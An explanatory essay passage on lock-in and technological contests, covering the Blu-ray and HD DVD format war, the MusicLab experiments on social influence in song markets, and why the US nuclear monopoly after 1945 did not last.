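### When both sponsors understand the contest

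B only narrowly beats a sponsored rival. If B's cost tomorrow were 9 instead of 8, A's sponsor could cut its price to 6 today and B's sponsor only to 7, so A would win. A change of 1 in B's cost tomorrow changes the gap between the sponsors' lowest prices by 2, because it alters what each could earn by winning. The result therefore depends more on future costs when both sponsors are well informed, and those are the costs an outsider is least likely to know.

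The winner also keeps very little of the profit from lock-in, because most of it goes to the early buyers. B's sponsor has to charge slightly less than 7 today, so it loses 6 per buyer to earn 7 later.

Sponsors of similar strength therefore have a reason to agree on one standard in advance. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) distinguishes a battle to establish a standard from ordinary competition within a shared one. One may reduce firms' profits more than the other. Firms may disagree about which they prefer, and either side may get its way. *Co-Opetition and Prelaunch in Standard Setting for Developing Technologies* argues that committing to a technology before it is fully developed, as companies did with the compact disc, can be profitable.

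The result is easier to predict when the sponsors are unequal. Suppose B's sponsor can't borrow more than 5 per buyer. Then it can't charge less than 8 today, and A wins. A also wins if B's sponsor doesn't realise what it could earn tomorrow, because it then won't sell below 13, and the result is the same as if B had no sponsor.

A reputation for persistence can also decide the contest. Suppose everyone knows that A's sponsor would stay in the market after losing today, while B's would leave. If A wins today, its sponsor will have no competitor tomorrow. If tomorrow's buyers are willing to pay up to 17, the sponsor will earn 7 instead of 3, so it can cut its price to 3 today and beat B.

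A rich sponsor may not have to spend its money to win. Farrell and Klemperer explain that buyers may expect a rich firm to do whatever it takes to win. A few lost sales don't change that expectation, so the firm can win with a worse offer than its rival's. An observer could predict this outcome, but not from the quality of the products.

How a sponsor uses a lead depends on its patience. Arthur and Ruszczynski (1994), in *Strategic pricing in markets with increasing returns*, studied firms that set prices over many periods. According to Farrell and Klemperer's summary, a large firm that cares mainly about immediate profit tends to charge high prices and lose market share, while a more patient one keeps prices low and strengthens its position.

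### Blu-ray against HD DVD

Sony led the companies behind Blu-ray, and Toshiba led those behind HD DVD. Both formats used a blue laser to store high-definition films. Blu-ray discs held more, while HD DVDs were cheaper to make because they suited existing DVD factories. The two sides tried to agree on a common format but gave up in August 2005. One obstacle was that the owners of the standard could expect billions of dollars in royalties.

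At first the six major film studios split evenly between the two formats. Sony's own studio, Disney and Fox chose Blu-ray, and Universal, Paramount and Warner chose HD DVD. Paramount and Warner later released films in both formats.

Some of the dates and figures below come from ABC News' *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray Disc*, IT Pro's *The HD DVD vs Blu-Ray format war timeline* and CDRinfo's *Blu-ray Gains the 93 Percent of Hardware Sales in 2008*.

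| Date | Event | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2006 | Toshiba launches the first HD DVD player, in Japan | The player costs the equivalent of $936 |
| 11 November 2006 | Sony launches the PlayStation 3, a games console that plays Blu-ray films, in Japan | |
| April 2007 | | Blu-ray has 70 per cent of the high-definition film market; North American sales of HD DVD players reach 100,000 |
| June 2007 | Blockbuster, the largest American film rental chain, decides to stock only Blu-ray in most shops | Blu-ray had over 70 per cent of high-definition rentals in a trial at 250 shops |
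| August 2007 | Paramount drops Blu-ray | Toshiba reportedly provides $150 million in incentives to Paramount and DreamWorks Animation |
| 4 January 2008 | Warner announces that it will drop HD DVD | Customers buy 15,257 Blu-ray players and 14,558 HD DVD players that week |
| The following week | | Customers buy 21,770 Blu-ray players and 1,758 HD DVD players |
| 19 February 2008 | Toshiba withdraws | Customers have bought about 10.5 million PlayStation 3 consoles and 1 million HD DVD players |

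The PlayStation 3 was Sony's main way of gaining Blu-ray users. Its American price started at $500, but each console cost more than $800 to make, including an estimated $125 for the Blu-ray drive. Sony later reported losing about $3.3 billion on the hardware up to mid-2008. Only part of this loss went toward promoting Blu-ray, since Sony could also expect to recover console losses through game sales. At $125 each, the drives in 10.5 million consoles would have cost about $1.3 billion.

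Sony had ten times as many machines in use, but its lead in film sales was much smaller. According to Infopackets' *No Wonder Warner Went Blu*, Blu-ray's promoters reported that their discs outsold HD DVDs by 2 to 1 in 2007 and led in every week of the year. The machine and disc figures cover different periods and probably different countries, but many console owners seem to have bought few films. Farrell and Klemperer point out that network effects usually come from using a product, not merely having one. A sponsor that gives away or subsidises machines may therefore gain less influence than one would expect from the number of machines.

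In June 2007 Toshiba began fitting HD DVD drives in all its laptops, and in August it gained Paramount as an exclusive partner, reportedly for $150 million. Blu-ray discs continued to outsell HD DVDs each week, but the deal probably prolonged the contest by giving buyers a reason to doubt that Blu-ray would get all the films they wanted.

### Warner's decision

Warner's announcement left HD DVD with two of the six major studios (Los Angeles Times, *DVD format war appears to be over*). Warner argued that the contest was hurting film sales (Fortt 2008, *Warner*). Sales of films on ordinary DVDs had fallen for the first time in 2007, so the studios had a strong reason to want the contest to end.

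Blu-ray's share of player sales, excluding games consoles, jumped from 51 to 93 per cent in a week. The number of machines already in people's homes can hardly have changed in that time, so buyers must have been reacting to what they expected to happen. HD DVD's weekly sales fell by 12,800 while Blu-ray's rose by only about 6,500, so some buyers may have decided to wait. The figures cover only one week, and the analyst who supplied them warned at the time against reading too much into them.

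Toshiba then cut its prices by about half, without success. A lower price could make up for some missing films, but buyers now had reason to expect that hardly any new films would soon be coming out on HD DVD. Wal-Mart announced that it would sell only Blu-ray at its 4,000 American stores, and Toshiba withdrew three days later. Onscreen Asia's *Toshiba concedes defeat in DVD format war* (2008) quotes Toshiba's president, Atsutoshi Nishida, calling Warner's decision "a real bolt out of the blue". In the Los Angeles Times' *Blu-ray winner by KO in high-definition war*, Nishida blamed the defeat on Warner and on the retailers that followed it.

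Millions of households were choosing players, but six studios largely determined which player was worth buying. With so few large decisions, chance can outweigh a modest advantage. If Warner had chosen HD DVD instead, each format would have had three studios, and the contest could have continued for much longer.

Warner had a good commercial reason to prefer Blu-ray, which accounted for 60 per cent of its high-definition disc sales in 2007, according to Infopackets' *Blu-ray Scores Major Victory in Format War*. Sony's consoles had helped to create that preference and so made Warner's choice more likely. But a 60 per cent share was low enough that Warner could have kept releasing films in both formats.

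### The price of early influence

A capable strategist, whether a company or an AI, can make the result predictable only if it can exert early influence with few resources, it recognises the tipping point, and its rivals cannot respond in kind.

Arthur's worked example lets us estimate the cost of early influence. If A and B start level, B has a 1/3 chance of winning, and it locks in once it leads by 20 adopters. Suppose B's sponsor pays every adopter just enough to make an R-adopter, who naturally prefers A, choose B. The first payment is 2 units, and each later one is 0.1 smaller because B's following has grown. The table shows the total cost of guaranteeing that B wins, depending on when the sponsor starts paying.

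| Position when the payments begin | Adoptions needed | Total payments |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 20 | About 21 units |
| A leads by 20 | 40 | About 82 units |
| A leads by 110 | 130 | About 850 units |

The cost rises roughly with the square of the distance to B's barrier. A sponsor that would probably lose can therefore guarantee a win by acting at the start, for a small fraction of what it would have to pay later.

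Experimenters can show customers a false ranking of songs at almost no cost, but Sony had to manufacture real consoles at a loss before it knew whether their owners would buy films.

In theory, a better contract could make early influence much cheaper. Farrell and Klemperer describe a seller that promises buyers a very low price if too few others join them. Each buyer is then safe whatever the others do, so everyone accepts, and the seller never has to charge that price. But such contracts seem rare. A new supplier may not have the money to keep the promise if the technology fails, and buyers may suspect that the small print will let it avoid doing so.

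### Would anyone recognise the tipping point?

A strategist who doesn't know where the barriers are may stop too soon. If B's sponsor stops paying at a lead of 15 instead of 20, it saves only 1.5 units, and A still has a 1/6 chance of winning.

Companies and analysts disagreed about how close the disc contest was to being settled. Blu-ray already had 70 per cent of the film market in April 2007, but five months later analysts still expected at least another year of competition. In November, Sony's chief executive, Howard Stringer, called the contest a stalemate, and in January Warner's decision surprised the president of Toshiba.

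Blu-ray discs outsold HD DVD discs by 2 to 1 in 2007, but sales of stand-alone players were about equal until Warner's announcement. An observer at the end of the year could reasonably have expected Blu-ray to win, but would have needed to know Warner's plans to predict that Toshiba would withdraw within two months. Warner's executives could forecast the result better than either format's sponsor, because they were about to make the decision that settled it.

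### When rivals respond in kind

In Arthur's example, A's sponsor can cancel the effect of B's payments by matching them. Adopters then follow their original preferences, and A's chance of winning from a level start is again 2/3. Both sponsors have spent money, but the outcome is as unpredictable as it was before either understood the feedback. If one runs out of money while the contest is still open, the other can keep paying until it wins. Predicting the winner then requires knowing how much each sponsor can spend and when it would give up.

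The modem maker US Robotics met this problem in the 1990s. *Standards wars* (Varian, 1998) describes how the company tried to establish its own design for 56K modems, which connected computers to the internet by telephone, before its rivals could act. Rockwell and Lucent answered with a competing design, and the two sides settled in December 1997.

The internet providers that bought these modems also behaved strategically. Farrell and Klemperer cite research by Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, who found that providers in the same local market chose different designs more often than chance would predict. The researchers attribute this to each provider's wish to set itself apart from its competitors. When adopters gain by being different, an early lead may not grow.

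Sony's most important move was to put a Blu-ray player in every PlayStation 3, whether or not the buyer wanted one. Toshiba could match some of Sony's other moves, but not this one. Microsoft sold an HD DVD drive as an optional extra for its Xbox 360, but used ordinary discs for the games. Including the player in every console gave Sony a lasting advantage in the number of machines, much as JVC's alliances had done for VHS. Toshiba's deal with Paramount still helped keep the result uncertain until Warner, the only major studio not yet committed to one format, made its choice.

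HD DVD failed despite heavy spending by its sponsor. Sony's record also shows that size and experience don't guarantee success. Shapiro and Varian's *The Art of Standards Wars* lists Sony's MiniDisc and Philips's digital compact cassette among the sponsored formats that flopped. Neither company could persuade enough people to replace the formats they already used.

Blu-ray's victory did not immediately persuade people to buy it. Sales of stand-alone Blu-ray players fell by 40 per cent in February 2008 and recovered by only 2 per cent in March. The players cost about $300, while a DVD player that improved the picture on a high-definition television cost about $70. In later years many households began to stream films instead, which reduced the value of controlling the disc standard.

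## The MusicLab experiment: rerunning the same market

Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, which then sold millions of copies. Its success may have been partly luck, or the publishers may have misjudged what readers wanted. We can't tell which from sales figures, because they all come from the one history that happened. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain that to find out, someone would have to go back to the day the book came out and rerun events many times. If the book sold well in only some of the reruns, chance must have played a part.

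The keyboard, videocassette and disc contests raise the same difficulty. A single history also provides no separate measure of quality, since people may think well of a product partly because it succeeded.

Researchers at Columbia University built a market small enough to rerun, which nobody can do with the book trade. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports how 14,341 visitors to a website called MusicLab chose among the same 48 songs in several separate copies of the market.

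### The design

The songs came from little-known bands, and two experts in popular music recognised none of them. The researchers asked participants about three similar bands that weren't in the experiment, and participants claimed to know those bands about as often as they claimed to know a band that didn't exist.

Each participant picked a song from a menu, listened to it, gave it one to five stars and then decided whether to download it. They could do this with as many songs as they liked. A fifth of them, chosen at random, formed the independent condition and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody could see the counts in another world.

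The researchers ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, the menu was a grid that listed the songs in a different random order for each person. In experiment 2, it was a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. A participant had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to whichever song was leading at the time in experiment 1, and almost a 50 per cent chance in experiment 2.

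Participants in the independent condition couldn't see what others chose, so a song's share of their downloads provides a measure of quality that real markets lack. Salganik and Watts later preferred to call this "appeal", because it records only what this group liked.

### How far the worlds diverged

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If m<sub>i</sub> is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs, then

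G = (sum of |m<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>j</sub>| over all i and j) / 2S.

It is 0 if all the songs do equally well, and 47/48 if one of the 48 songs gets every download.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference in a song's share between each of the 28 possible pairs of worlds, then averaged these differences over all pairs and all songs. A score of 0 would mean that every song did equally well in every world. The independent condition had only one world, but with twice as many people, so they split it at random into two halves and compared those, repeating the split 1,000 times.

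The Gini coefficients below come from Salganik and Watts. The unpredictability scores come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), which reanalysed the data.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality, eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability, independent condition | 0.005 | 0.004 |
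| Unpredictability, influence worlds | 0.008 | 0.0127 |

The average song has 1/48 of the downloads, or 2.1 per cent. In experiment 2, a song's share typically differed by 1.27 percentage points between two worlds, about 60 per cent of the average share. Unpredictability is above 0 even in the independent condition, because two random groups of 700 people never choose exactly alike. The excess over that baseline is the effect of letting people see the download counts, and in both experiments it is clearly too large to be chance. The evidence that a stronger signal made outcomes less predictable is weaker. Unpredictability rose by about half from experiment 1 to experiment 2, but Salganik and Watts put the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference at about 6 per cent.

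The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs were the most unpredictable in market share, while songs of middling quality were the most unpredictable in rank.

Even in experiment 2, the same song usually led. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reanalyzed the data and found that song 25 was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds. In the remaining world it lost to song 31, which did not do especially well anywhere else. A forecaster who had seen a few of the worlds could therefore have predicted the winner of the next one with some confidence, but not the size of its share.

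### How much a forecaster could learn beforehand

Salganik and Watts also tested forecasts. They added up the errors in the predicted shares of all 48 songs, for a total between 0 and 2. Predicting that all songs in a world of experiment 2 will get equal shares gives an average error of 0.77. Predicting that the world will match the results of the independent condition gives an error of 0.65. Knowing what people like when they choose alone therefore reduces the error by only 16 per cent.

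That figure probably understates how well a good forecaster could do. Showing download counts makes the market shares more unequal, so a forecast copied from the independent condition gives the leading songs too small a share. A forecast copied from one parallel world would not have done much better. The average difference of 0.0127 per song adds up to an error of 0.61 over 48 songs, a reduction of 21 per cent. Each world is a noisy predictor of the others, but averaging several removes much of the noise. The songs' average ranks over the eight worlds of experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with their average ranks in experiment 2.

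Results from one audience were almost useless for predicting results in another. For a third experiment, Salganik and Watts emailed and recruited 2,930 people who were generally older and more international than the first participants. Using a world from this experiment to predict a world in experiment 2 reduced the error by 2 per cent, and predicting in the other direction was slightly worse than assuming equal shares. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by a singer called Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third experiment. This difference is as likely to reflect the audiences' different tastes as luck.

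Outcomes in the third experiment also seem to have been more predictable than in experiment 2, and using the independent results to predict them reduced the error by 38 per cent. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because participants listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

### What people hear and what they keep

Krumme and colleagues divide each choice into two steps. A participant first decides which song to sample and then, after hearing it, whether to download it. They argue that the counts affect only the first step.

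In their model, the chance that a listener samples song i is proportional to

v<sub>i</sub> × (αA<sub>i</sub> + D<sub>i</sub>),

where v<sub>i</sub> is how much attention the song's place on the screen attracts, A<sub>i</sub> is the appeal of its title, and D<sub>i</sub> is its number of downloads so far. The listener then downloads it with a fixed probability q<sub>i</sub>, its quality. The constant α works like a stock of imaginary downloads, which the songs share out at the start according to the appeal of their titles. The best fit is 900 for experiment 1 and 200 for experiment 2. Each world ended with roughly 1,000 real downloads, so by the end the counts supplied about half of the songs' pull in experiment 1 and five sixths in experiment 2.

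The evidence that influence affects only which songs people listen to, and not whether they then download them, is indirect. The model comes close to the observed inequality and unpredictability with the download probabilities held fixed. Krumme and colleagues also show that the songs people most often sampled in the independent condition were not the ones they most often downloaded after listening. But those people saw no download counts, so their behaviour isn't evidence of how counts would have affected their decisions to download. In experiment 2, participants downloaded 40 per cent of the songs they heard in the influence worlds and 38 per cent in the independent condition. The counts may have led participants to better songs, or made them slightly more willing to download the songs they heard.

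If the model is right, the feedback strength β was 1 once real downloads outweighed the imaginary ones, because a song's chance of gaining the next download was then proportional to its existing downloads multiplied by its fitness, q. In the urn model with β = 1, the fittest competitor always wins eventually, though perhaps very late. This description fits Experiment 1 because the random order gave no song a lasting advantage in position.

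Sorting songs by popularity changes the result. Suppose 40 per cent of people who listen to song X download it, compared with 50 per cent for song Y, and the top place attracts twice as many listeners as the next. If X is at the top and an equally popular Y is second, X gains 0.8 downloads for every 0.5 that Y gains. X therefore keeps pulling away although Y is better, but Y would have pulled away if it had reached the top first. Either song can lock in, much as either could with β above 1.

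Krumme and colleagues' simulations of experiment 2 are consistent with this. When the simulation runs for 100,000 listens instead of the actual 2,500 or so, unpredictability falls only from 0.012 to 0.0083 if people can see the counts. It falls to 0.00005 if they can't. That figure looks too low, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of listens and should still be about 0.0008, but either value is a small fraction of 0.0083.

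### False popularity

In the first experiments, every song started with the same download count. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested what happens when a bad song gets a large lead, using 12,207 participants. After a start-up period with true counts, they inverted the ranking in two worlds by swapping the count of the most downloaded song with that of the least downloaded, the second with the second-last, and so on. Later participants saw these false counts, and the website added new real downloads to them.

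For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs tended to recover. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examined the same data pair by pair. The inversion had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, the better song then won a larger share of the pair's new downloads than it would have won if downloads had followed the displayed counts. Among the second half of participants, the best song beat the worst by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other.

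These accounts are compatible, because a bad song at the top of the list can get far more downloads than it otherwise would and still lose ground. The experiment stopped while the better songs were catching up, so it doesn't show how many of the false leads would have lasted. The 75–74 result is closer to a tie than a recovery, but the best song had started from the bottom of a list that people had to scroll through.

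### Do such markets correct themselves?

Van de Rijt argues that better options usually recover from a bad start. For a worse option A to stay ahead of B, he says, the next person must choose A with a probability at least as high as A's share of past choices. Suppose that only 15 per cent of people would choose A on their own, but 95 per cent of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent choose A. If the groups are the same size, A's total share falls to 75 per cent. The following group then chooses A 45 per cent of the time, and A's share keeps falling towards 15 per cent.

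In the urn model, an option that is ahead but less fit can meet this condition only if β is above 1. Van de Rijt in effect claims that seeing other people's choices rarely produces feedback that strong.

Several experiments that he reviews allow a rough estimate of β. In 2014, he and his colleagues published an experiment in which they gave randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter no donation, one or four, and new product reviews on the site Epinions no positive rating, one or four. Margetts and colleagues showed people petitions with different numbers of signatures. In a laboratory game by Goeree and colleagues, players saw all the earlier guesses and a ball drawn from one of two urns, then guessed which urn the ball came from. The last column of the table applies the urn model's formula to van de Rijt's figures.

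| Experiment | Lead | Response | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 4 donations against 1 | 1.91 times as many later donations | 0.47 |
| Epinions | 4 positive ratings against 1 | 0.91 times as many later ratings | About 0 |
| Petitions | Over a million signatures against fewer than 100 | 67 per cent signed instead of 62 | Below 0.01 |
| Guessing game | 90 or 64 per cent of earlier players had guessed wrong | 77 or 57 per cent also guessed wrong | 0.57 |

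All these values are well below 1, so the leads should fade. These are rough estimates, though, and the Kickstarter difference between one donation and four could be due to chance. Kickstarter projects and petitions also don't compete as directly as the songs did. The first donation had a much larger effect than the next three. Projects that received four donations collected 8.16 times as many later donations as those that received none, which implies that a single donation multiplied later donations by about 4.3. Yet the boosted projects were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

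Van de Rijt then split each world's downloads in the original MusicLab data into an earlier and a later half. He compared the songs' order in each half with their order in the independent condition. A correlation of 1 would mean the orders were identical. The table shows his results averaged over the eight worlds. The last column shows the correlation we would expect in the later half if people had ignored the counts.

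| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In experiment 1, later participants chose songs almost as if they couldn't see the download counts. In seven of experiment 2's eight worlds, choices moved toward this pattern but didn't reach it. In the eighth, where song 31 beat song 25, they moved away from it.

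This seems to conflict with the 2006 paper, whose supplement reports that unpredictability had levelled off and would probably have changed little with more participants. Part of the difference comes from the measures used. Total market shares change slowly because they include all the early downloads. They also depend heavily on the few biggest songs, whereas a rank correlation gives every song equal weight.

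To see whether correction would eventually be complete, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with longer trials. He recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to choose between two options in each of seven areas, including wallpaper, music and election candidates. He picked pairs that were hard to choose between and made the less liked option look more popular. In every trial, the better option eventually took a stable lead.

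Van de Rijt's results are the best evidence that such markets correct themselves, but his participants each had only two options and could easily consider both. Half of MusicLab's participants listened to one song or none. A good song low on a sorted list can lose just because nobody plays it. Van de Rijt excludes markets where unpopular options are hard to find or where popularity makes an option more useful, so his results don't apply to VHS once film rental took off.

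### The effect of the display

If an item's position affects whether people sample it, whoever arranges the list can change how predictable the market is. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues tested this in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2017), using ten science news stories and 1,621 visitors. They created 16 worlds of about 100 people each and used each of four ways of arranging the stories in four worlds. Each visitor could recommend at most one story. A story's quality here means the proportion of its readers who recommended it.

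| Order of stories | Recommendations visible? | Average share of the leading story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest quality first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest quality first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the most recommended story came first, a different story won in each of the four worlds, and two of the winners were low quality. In two worlds the winner was the first story that anyone recommended. When the best stories came first and visitors could still see the recommendations, the same two stories, of similar quality, took first place in all four worlds, and unpredictability was significantly lower than with the popularity ranking. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that social influence alone doesn't make a market unpredictable.

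They also offer a more direct test of Krumme and colleagues' claim about the second step. The proportion of a story's readers who recommended it did not vary detectably with its position or with the type of display. With so few readers per story, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

Each world was also very short, with only about 30 to 50 recommendations. Van de Rijt's correction had little time to work, so the popularity ranking may look worse than it would have after several thousand visitors. But even when the order was random, the top place attracted about 30 per cent of clicks, three times what it would have got if clicks were spread equally. The best stories appealed to about 50 per cent of their readers and the worst to about 35 per cent. That difference in quality may never overcome such a large difference in attention.

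The quality ranking combined readers' reactions from all 16 worlds, which an ordinary website couldn't do. If each visitor read one story, an average story had about 160 readers in total but only 10 in any one world. With 10 readers, the standard error of a 40 per cent recommendation rate is about 15 percentage points, as large as the gap between the best and worst stories. With 160 it is about 4 points. A website with a single history would therefore need many more readers to work out which stories to put first.

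## Nuclear weapons: why a technological lead did not last

Being ahead in a technology does not always help a country get further ahead. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945 and was the only country to have one for the next four years. It also had the world's largest economy, which the war had left undamaged. But the Soviet Union caught up, testing its own bomb in August 1949 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb six years later.

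Competitors in a technology race, unlike the songs in MusicLab's rankings, can respond to their position. The one behind may work harder or copy the leader, and the leader may relax or speed up. How long a lead lasts therefore depends partly on these reactions.

### The race from 1945 to 1955

The first bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, also uses the fusion of light atoms. In the most powerful design, a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage.

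| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years |
| First fission bomb | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years |
| First two-stage thermonuclear device | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 3 years |

The last interval looks much shorter if it ends with the Soviet test of August 1953, in which fusion fuel boosted a fission bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who stressed that this test came only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb. But the 1953 bomb had a single stage and was one twenty-sixth as powerful as the American device. The Soviet Union was, however, the first to drop a two-stage bomb from a plane, in November 1955. The American device of 1952 was far too big for an aircraft to carry.

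Warhead counts are another way to measure the lead. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by the Indian disarmament group CNDP. The last column shows how many years earlier the United States reached the Soviet total.

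| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | American lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | | |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 4 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 | 4 to 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 18 | 3 to 4 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 10 | 4 to 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 5 to 6 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 | 6 to 7 |

Norris and Kristensen's count of American warheads is higher, at 3,057 for 1955, so the ratios are approximate. Even so, between 1949 and 1955 the ratio fell sharply, while the difference in numbers grew from 169 to 2,222 and the lead in years got slightly longer. The Soviet Union was therefore catching up by the first measure but not by the other two.

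### When would the Soviet Union succeed?

Early forecasts of the first Soviet bomb differed by decades. According to the security website War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had been much closer. In September 1944 they told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years.

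The CIA's forecasts got worse with time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 the agency's analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" one (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). They repeated the forecast five days before the Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they still gave mid-1953 in a September 1949 paper, three days before Truman announced the test.

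The analysts were wrong mainly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, with a uranium content of at least 50 per cent, and an Anglo-American trust bought control of supplies abroad. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Relying on pre-war geological surveys, the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium for a large programme. They did not know about low-grade but usable deposits in the Urals.

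The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts decided that the reserves were too small to support this output and kept their original figures.

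The Soviet project closely matched the American timetable, although Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The United States took 957 days to get from its first reactor to its first bomb. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had only just reached the reactor stage, so they estimated January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Adding 957 days gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the real test. A match this close is partly luck, but it suggests that the analysts' mistakes were about uranium and the starting date.

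### What imitation and espionage saved

Soviet scientists already knew that a bomb was possible. The Smyth report, the American government's official account of the project, was published in August 1945 and described the main methods of producing the materials. German specialists also helped. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for Nazi Germany, set up uranium production at Elektrostal, near Moscow.

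Spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb. Klehr and Haynes, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, name three Soviet agents at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Theodore Hall. They also describe the search for a fourth. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

David Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union months or even years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, wrote that espionage had provided very important guidelines for its research. But CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that the espionage had brought no benefit.

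Even if espionage saved two years, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without it in 1951, well before the CIA's estimate of mid-1953. The American monopoly would have lasted six years instead of four. Soviet designers also tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own in 1951, so they didn't depend on the American design for long. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These countries had very different amounts of outside help, which suggests that espionage affected when the Soviet Union got the bomb much more than whether it got one.

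### The case for using the monopoly

Some people urged the United States to act before its lead disappeared. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly proposed starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

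They reasoned that if a conflict was coming anyway, it would be far less destructive while only one side had the bomb. This assumes that the conflict was likely and that an attack would have worked. Forty years of cold war without a nuclear exchange make the first assumption doubtful in hindsight.

The second assumption was weak for most of the monopoly. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In early 1947 none was fully assembled. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have occupied much of western Europe.

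Threats were not obviously effective either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, before it had an atomic bomb. The American monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, but it did not prevent the blockade. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal that would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were in place.

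In April 1950 NSC 68, a US government strategy paper, advised against preventive war on moral and practical grounds and recommended a huge increase in military spending instead. The National Security Archive describes the loss of the nuclear monopoly as one of the reasons for the paper.

This refusal mattered because nuclear weapons produce very little positive feedback by themselves. A firm can spend the profits from one product on developing the next, but a bomb in storage earns nothing and doesn't help anyone build another. The main way to make a temporary lead permanent was to use the bombs, or threaten to use them, to stop the Soviet programme. Without that, the United States could only try to build faster than the Soviet Union.

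### Who works harder, the leader or the laggard?

Leaders often have lower costs because they have more experience. Suppose that each doubling of total output cuts the cost of the next unit by 20 per cent. A producer that has made 800 units has about half the unit cost of one that has made 100. But if each makes another 1,000, their totals are 1,800 and 1,100, and the leader's unit cost is only 15 per cent lower. Learning by doing keeps widening a lead only if the leader keeps producing much more than its rival.

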